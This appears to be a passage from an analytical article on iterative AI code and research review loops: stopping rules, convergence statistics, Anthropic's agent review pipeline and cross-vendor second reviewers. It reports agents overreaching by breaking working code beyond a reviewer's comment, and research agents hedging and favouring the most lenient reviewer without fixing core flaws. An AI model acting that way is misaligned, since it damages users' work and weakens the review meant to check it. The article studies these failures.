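The revised version of the paper reports a significant downward trend in the counts (p = 0.008), using the Mann–Kendall test, which compares every pair of rounds. The defect count was lower in the later round for 30 of the 36 pairs, higher for four and equal for two. If the order of the nine counts were random, a trend that strong would occur less than 1 per cent of the time.

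However, the trend doesn't show that it was right to stop. The expected number of finds also fell every round in the 20-defect document, which still had about seven defects after the sixth round. Calboreanu reports the test only as a description of the counts, because repairs and the change in scope meant the rounds were not independent.

He stopped after one clean pass but advises anyone who repeats the study to require two in a row. The counts support that advice. Rounds six to eight found an average of two defects each. If later rounds had followed a Poisson distribution with that average, the chance of a clean pass would have been 14 per cent for one round and 2 per cent for two in a row. A second clean pass would still give no evidence about defects that Claude can't recognise, and Claude had also written the instructions.

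*Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (Abenhaïm, 2026) describes a longer loop that did continue until two passes in a row needed no corrections. GPT-5.6 Sol changed 189 files of a program with more than 700,000 lines so that a request would keep running after the user closed its panel. It then compared the code with a written specification in 17 fresh sessions and corrected what it found. The numbers of corrections were, in order, 10, 12, 9, 21, 2, 7, 8, 13, 6, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 10, 0 and 0.

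The specification stayed fixed throughout these checks, so counts can fluctuate even when no one plans a change in what the reviewer checks. A rule to stop once a check found two or fewer problems would have ended the audit at the fifth check, with 62 of the 116 corrections still to come. The removal estimate can't be calculated from the first two checks because the second found more problems than the first.

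The two clean checks at the end are stronger evidence than Calboreanu's single clean check. The tenth to fourteenth checks averaged 3.6 corrections each, and at that rate two clean checks in a row would happen by chance less than one time in a thousand. The reviewer had probably run out of defects it could report, unless the last two sessions differed in some other way.

An earlier stage of the same project suggests caution about sudden clean passes. Before writing any code, the model reviewed the specification 14 times. The tenth to thirteenth reviews led to 11, 7, 9 and 8 corrections, and the fourteenth to none. Abenhaïm then fixed the specification, with 160 files in its scope, but the work eventually touched 189. The specification had not anticipated the full extent of the change, though this doesn't prove it was wrong. He observed no bugs in about thirty later sessions with the program.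 His company makes the coding agent, and nobody independent has checked the result.

### Four vendors' models on a small document

Because Claude had both written and audited the AEGIS instructions, Calboreanu tested whether other companies' models would find similar defects. In the small test described earlier, models from four vendors each applied the final checklist three times to four short files about an invented system, not to the real files. The models missed different defects, but together they found all five he had planted.

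*Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* describes the misses as blind spots specific to each vendor, but three runs are too few to establish that. A model with a 50 per cent chance of finding a defect in each run would miss it in all three runs one time in eight. The differences give some support to using more than one vendor's model, although a fairer test would compare 12 mixed runs with 12 runs of the best single model.

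The test was also much easier than the audit. The files were about one sixtieth as long as the real instructions and had roughly six times as many known defects per line. The planted defects were of types that Calboreanu had found in the audit, and the checklist had developed alongside those types. The result therefore shows that other models can use the checklist, but not what they would have found in AEGIS after round nine.

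### Agreement on type and severity

Calboreanu alone assigned the types and severity grades. For a second opinion on 18 of the defects, he used the panel of four models described earlier. The panel's most common answer matched his type for 15 defects and his severity grade for 13.

Cohen's kappa adjusts such figures for the agreement that two graders would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

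Chance agreement on type was about 16 per cent, because there are seven types and none dominates. Observed agreement of 83 per cent therefore gives a kappa of 0.80. Severity has three grades and most defects were medium, so chance agreement was about 49 per cent. Observed agreement of 72 per cent gives a kappa of 0.46.

Agreement with a panel of models doesn't show that a human engineer would choose the same labels. The panel also saw only descriptions of the defects, some of which may have been exaggerated. Calboreanu says that using a human as the second rater would be a stronger check.

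A nitpick rule depends on the line between low and medium severity, and some of the five disagreements over severity may have been between medium and high. But in round six, whether the audit continued would have depended on the grade given to the version-history entry. A low grade would have ended the audit with three high-severity mismatches still in the files, which rounds seven and eight found.

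## What teams report from review loops in daily use

Unlike Calboreanu, working teams usually report only how many rounds their loops take, how often a reviewer comments, or how one loop went wrong. Nobody planted the defects these reports describe, so they are more realistic than most experiments, but they usually lack a comparison group.

### How the Claude Code team reviews its changes

Claude writes about 90 per cent of the code for Anthropic's Claude Code, according to *How the Claude Code team does code review*, an October 2026 post by Wang with Addy Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt. Changes arrive too fast for people to check line by line, so the team now has Claude do most of the reading.

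Before the author opens a pull request, Claude runs the tests and the build, and a second agent reviews the changed lines in a fresh context. Once the pull request is open, several agents look for bugs in parallel and other agents vote on each finding. A separate review covers security. According to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, a Japanese summary of the post, a finding becomes a comment only if enough agents agree on it. The system drops findings that concern only style or tidying.

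Each comment is labeled "Important", "Nit" or, for a bug that the pull request did not introduce, "Pre-existing". Every comment, even a nit, blocks the change until the author fixes the problem or closes the comment with a reason. A classifier also grades the risk of the change. Low-risk changes, such as edits to documentation, need no human approval if they pass the automatic checks. Ordinary product changes need one person's approval, and the riskiest need two.

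The votes should remove many false findings, though they may also remove real defects that too few agents accept. In Vagabond Research's test, models could explain a failure whenever someone pointed it out, even if they rarely raised it themselves, so voters may well confirm bugs they would not have found. But the voters are all Claude, so they may share the reviewer's mistakes.

The team also tests its reviewer. It collects pull requests that caused an incident or that it had to revert, and engineers who know the code confirm what each bug was and where it was. The team runs the reviewer on this collection every day and rescores it after any change to the prompt, tools or model. These bugs got past earlier checks, so they are probably harder to find than planted errors. But a bug enters the collection only after someone notices it, so the score doesn't cover bugs that are still unnoticed.

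### What the fall in reverts can show

From June to September 2026, the number of pull requests merged into Claude Code more than doubled, and the share the team had to revert fell by more than 40 per cent. These are relative changes, so the total number of reverts may still have risen. If merges exactly doubled and the share reverted fell by exactly 40 per cent, the team would have reverted 20 per cent more pull requests than before.

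A shift towards safer changes could produce the same result. Suppose the team merges 500 risky changes and reverts 9 per cent of them, and merges 500 routine changes and reverts 1 per cent. It reverts 50 of the 1,000 changes, or 5 per cent. If agents then add 1,000 more routine changes and nothing else differs, the team reverts 60 of 2,000, or 3 per cent. The number of changes has doubled and the share reverted has fallen by 40 per cent, with no improvement in review.

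Other parts of the process could also have lowered the rate. New features usually go to Anthropic's employees first, behind a flag, a switch that can turn a feature off without a new release. If the team switches off a faulty feature, it may never need to revert the code. The team also runs required tests and releases changes gradually. The published figures compare earlier months with later ones. Testing the effect of AI review would require comparing similar changes from the same weeks, some with AI review and some without.

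Anthropic's earlier figures have a similar weakness. ITPro's *Anthropic says ‘code review has become a bottleneck’* reports that the share of Anthropic's pull requests receiving substantive comments rose from 16 to 54 per cent with the new reviewer, and that engineers marked fewer than 1 per cent of its findings as incorrect. The second figure doesn't establish a precision of 99 per cent, because engineers may ignore a poor finding or make the suggested change just to be rid of it. The Claude Code team now sorts people's responses into four groups: they fixed the problem, called the finding wrong, said the behaviour was intended, or saw no problem. The last two can also indicate noise.

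### More than fifty rounds overnight

One internal pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review and repair in one night. According to @IT, the team used git blame, which shows when each line of code last changed, to check the places the reviewer kept flagging. About 59 per cent of that code had been there since the first review. The reviewer was finding a few more old bugs in each round, as it would if it had only a small chance of catching each bug in any one round.

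InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) describes this as a reviewer spending most of its effort on pre-existing code. Some of that code may have been part of the pull request, because the team compared against the first review rather than the codebase before the change.

The other 41 per cent or so had changed since the first review, so the repairs gave the reviewer many new problems to flag. These shares are only a rough guide to where the bugs came from, because an edit in one place can make an old line wrong somewhere else, and an edit that changes a faulty line without fixing it makes an old bug look new.

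Agents also prolong loops by acting on every minor comment, since each edit leads to another review. A human author might instead close the comment with a short reason. Anthropic charged $15 to $25 per review when it launched the public version, so 50 rounds at that price would cost $750 to $1,250.

The team now tracks the number of rounds a change needs as well as the reviewer's recall, and it has changed the rules for repeat reviews. According to paddo (2026), in *Claude Reviewing Claude*, a developer's response to the post, the reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink. @IT gives these results for internal pull requests:

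| Measure | Before the new rules | After |
|---|---|---|
| Passed in one round | 65% | 78% |
| Took five or more rounds | 8.9% | 1.5% |
| Average reviews before passing | 2.08 | 1.32 |

If one round counts as one review, the changes that didn't pass in the first round averaged 4.1 reviews before the new rules and 2.5 after. The loops became shorter, but a limit on rounds would shorten them however many defects remained. To find out whether shorter loops let more bugs through, the team would have to compare recall, or the number of bugs found later, between the two periods. The three-round limit can't explain why more changes passed in one round. Either the other new rules caused this or the changes were easier.

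Very long loops were unusual even before the new rules. On the Claude Code team, fewer than one change in ten took five or more rounds. By contrast, *The Infinite Bug Factory* (2026), an essay about such loops, imagines a consultant who is still finding bugs after the twentieth round and presents this as programmers' daily experience.

The team still has no circuit breaker, an automatic rule that would require stricter approval when reverts or incidents rise. Its engineers want one before they let more changes through without human approval. For now, the people who write the changes and an engineer on weekly duty watch the figures and respond.

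### A second model after Claude's review

The main objection in *Claude Reviewing Claude* is that Anthropic's process has no reviewer from another company. After Claude has reviewed a change, paddo has Codex, Grok or Gemini review it too. Claude then checks each of the second model's findings against the code and discards those it considers false.

The developer's logs from 20 September to 27 October 2026 contain 597 reports by second models. A pull request, branch or commit linked 51 of these reports to an earlier Claude review of the same change. In 45 of the 51, the second model found at least one bug that Claude confirmed, and in 29 it found a serious one. Codex and Grok independently found a bug that counted a refund twice after the payment service timed out. Another bug let one user read another user's files. About a quarter of the second models' findings were wrong.

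The 51 cases are reviews, and many of them cover the same change. The 44 serious bugs came from about ten changes, and one large pull request accounts for 12 of the 29 reviews that found a serious bug. A change that keeps failing is reviewed more often, so such changes are overrepresented in this log. Finding serious bugs in 29 of 51 reviews therefore doesn't mean that 57 per cent of the changes Claude passes contain one.

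Some of the bugs may not have existed when Claude reviewed the code, because the developer committed edits between some of the reviews. Claude's reviews ran at medium effort, and reviews at a higher setting might have found more. A small model extracted the counts from the reports, and the developer checked only a sample of those counts.

The log doesn't include a second Claude review of the same changes. Repeated reviews by one model also find new defects, so another Claude session might have found some of these bugs. A fair test would randomly assign each change that Claude had approved to either a fresh Claude session or another model, with no edits in between. Someone who didn't know which model had written each finding would then judge whether it was real.

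The developer has some evidence that models repeat their own mistakes, though it comes from writing code rather than reviewing it. On one task, Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four runs, while Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. A model that fails half the time would fail all four runs one time in 16, so a few such cases picked from a large set of tasks could occur by chance. On another task, no model from any company passed.

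### Research drafts that never passed review

A reviewer can often point to the faulty line in code, but the main fault in a research paper may be a poor choice of experiment made days earlier, and rewriting the text won't fix that.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data in tables no longer resemble the data a model was built to handle. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and further credit for computing. It had to write a paper good enough for NeurIPS, a leading conference, and researchers who had written the original papers graded the result.

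The agents could ask for a review from a separate session given only the finished paper and the conference's review form. Over fifteen rounds of revision, this reviewer never recommended acceptance. The human experts rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The reviewer raised many of the experts' objections. An expert thought the traits in the personas paper "appear hand-picked", and the reviewer also called them hand-picked in the agent's final self-review. In the other paper, the agent tried a few signals without success and concluded that no such signal could work. The expert called this "a huge leap", and the reviewer also noted that six failed statistics did not prove the general claim.

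The agents still didn't fix the main problems. They added caveats, narrowed their claims and reran some experiments, but neither abandoned its approach and started again. The agent working on data in tables rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then spent the 110 hours left before its original deadline on a paper arguing that the detector could not exist. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

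The caveats themselves probably did some harm. The expert on personas found that paper "dense and heavily hedged", and its last self-review included a complaint about "a 40-line hedged block that argues with hypothetical reviewers". A loop can thus answer each criticism but make the paper harder to read and leave the paper's main weakness in place.

Kirgis and colleagues also blame the way the agents used the reviews. The reviews listed serious faults among many minor ones, and the agents treated both as similarly important. Most verdicts were "Weak Reject", milder than the experts' judgements, which may have suggested that small revisions would be enough. Both agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside reviewing tools they consulted, which recommended accepting early drafts. Adding a reviewer can therefore make the work worse if the author can choose which reviewer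 to believe.

This experiment does not show how accurate the self-review was. Both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have given the same verdicts. Testing accuracy would require some good papers too. The human graders were also not blind. They knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way.

The researchers repeated the tabular-data experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's coding tool. The self-reviews again recommended rejection, and the agent again produced no new contribution. The agent spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, which left little for testing the best one. The repeated result makes it less likely that the first came from a peculiarity of Claude or its software, but the evidence still covers only two research questions.

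### Correct comments that lead to bad edits

The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment changed too little, but a model that repairs code can also change too much. The AI company Imbue (2026) found cases where a reviewer's comment was valid but the repairing model went beyond it and broke working code. Imbue calls this overreach and describes it as common among the failures it observed.

In one case, Claude Opus had reorganised how Ansible, a tool for managing servers, uses a Linux security feature. Its version scored 16 out of 17. Anthropic's review tool then reported a memory leak, a typing error and some unused code, and Imbue had Claude Sonnet fix these problems. Sonnet received either the full comments, which ran to over 6,000 characters, or summaries of under 1,000 characters. Imbue concludes that the extra detail makes overreach easier.

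The reviewer's precision doesn't reflect this kind of damage, because the findings are true. To detect it, a team would have to rerun the tests after each repair and check whether the edit went beyond the reported fault. Shorter comments might reduce the damage, but a team that tries them should also measure the repair rate, since a difficult bug may need a full explanation.

### Rules that practitioners use

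Some programmers repeat the review a set number of times. The "rule of five", associated with the developers Jeffrey Emanuel and Steve Yegge, calls for about five reviews. In *The Reflective Gap*, conikeec argues for repeating reviews because a single AI review is one sample from many possible reviews. Probability theory supports repetition but gives no particular reason to choose five. Like the five checks in Huang and Yang's proof loop, five reviews would catch most easy defects but could still miss many hard ones.

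Published logs of successive rounds are usually short. In Tech Trenches' *AI Coding Pipeline*, a developer describes having agents review a plan to redesign a chat feature before writing any code. The first pass found eight problems, including a change to content width that would have affected every user. A second, fresh pass found four more. The removal estimate from those counts is 8²/(8 − 4), or 16 problems in total, which would leave four unfound. The developer reports that something is usually still missing from a plan after the agents approve it. That fits the estimate, but two counts from one plan can't confirm it.

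Other teams keep running reviews until one finds nothing important. Anthropic's review tool makes this easy to automate by reporting separate counts of important findings, nits and pre-existing bugs. In its training material, Anthropic advises teams to reserve "Important" for findings that would break behaviour, leak data or breach a policy, and to limit nits to five per review.

That limit saves the reader time, but it can mislead a program that counts nits. Suppose a change has 20 nits and an agent fixes only the five that each review lists. The first four reviews would each list five nits, so the work would seem not to improve even though each round fixed a quarter of the original nits. Fixing all 20 would take at least four rounds, when one round with a longer list might have been enough.

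Some tools also let users change how certain a finding must be before it appears. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) describes a review command that shows only the most certain findings at its low effort setting and adds less certain ones at higher settings. Lowering the effort in later rounds can keep a loop from chasing doubtful findings, but it can also create the same false convergence as raising the severity threshold. The last setting carries over, so it is worth recording with each round.

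Many reviewers hold back weak findings by default. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reports that Copilot makes no comment in 29 per cent of its reviews, because GitHub prefers silence to noise. In Anthropic's figures from March 2026, 69 per cent of pull requests with fewer than 50 changed lines produced no findings. A team that stops when a review finds nothing should therefore know how often its reviewer reports nothing on small changes that contain bugs.

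A single broad prompt gave Cloudflare too many poor findings. The company reduced this noise by replacing the prompt with up to seven specialist reviewers and a coordinator that removes duplicates and rates severity. The coordinator can affect when a loop ends, because a real defect that it discards never reaches the editing session.

Review loops commonly stop after three rounds, and a person usually takes over. *Autonomous PR Review Loop*, one developer's published setup, stops after three rounds by default and escalates the change. It also makes at most one repair request for each version of the code, and Claude's own comments and commits can't restart the loop. These restrictions prevent several reviewers, or Claude's own replies, from triggering needless repairs.

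Contrast Security's *When AI Reviewers Cannot Agree* recommends treating a failure to converge as a reason to stop, even if reviewers are still reporting findings. In a controlled run, all the reviewers found the same security problem but disagreed about how to fix it. After three rounds and about half an hour, the list of findings had grown and the main problem remained. This was only one run, but the advice makes sense when reviewers propose incompatible fixes, because someone has to choose between them before another round can help.
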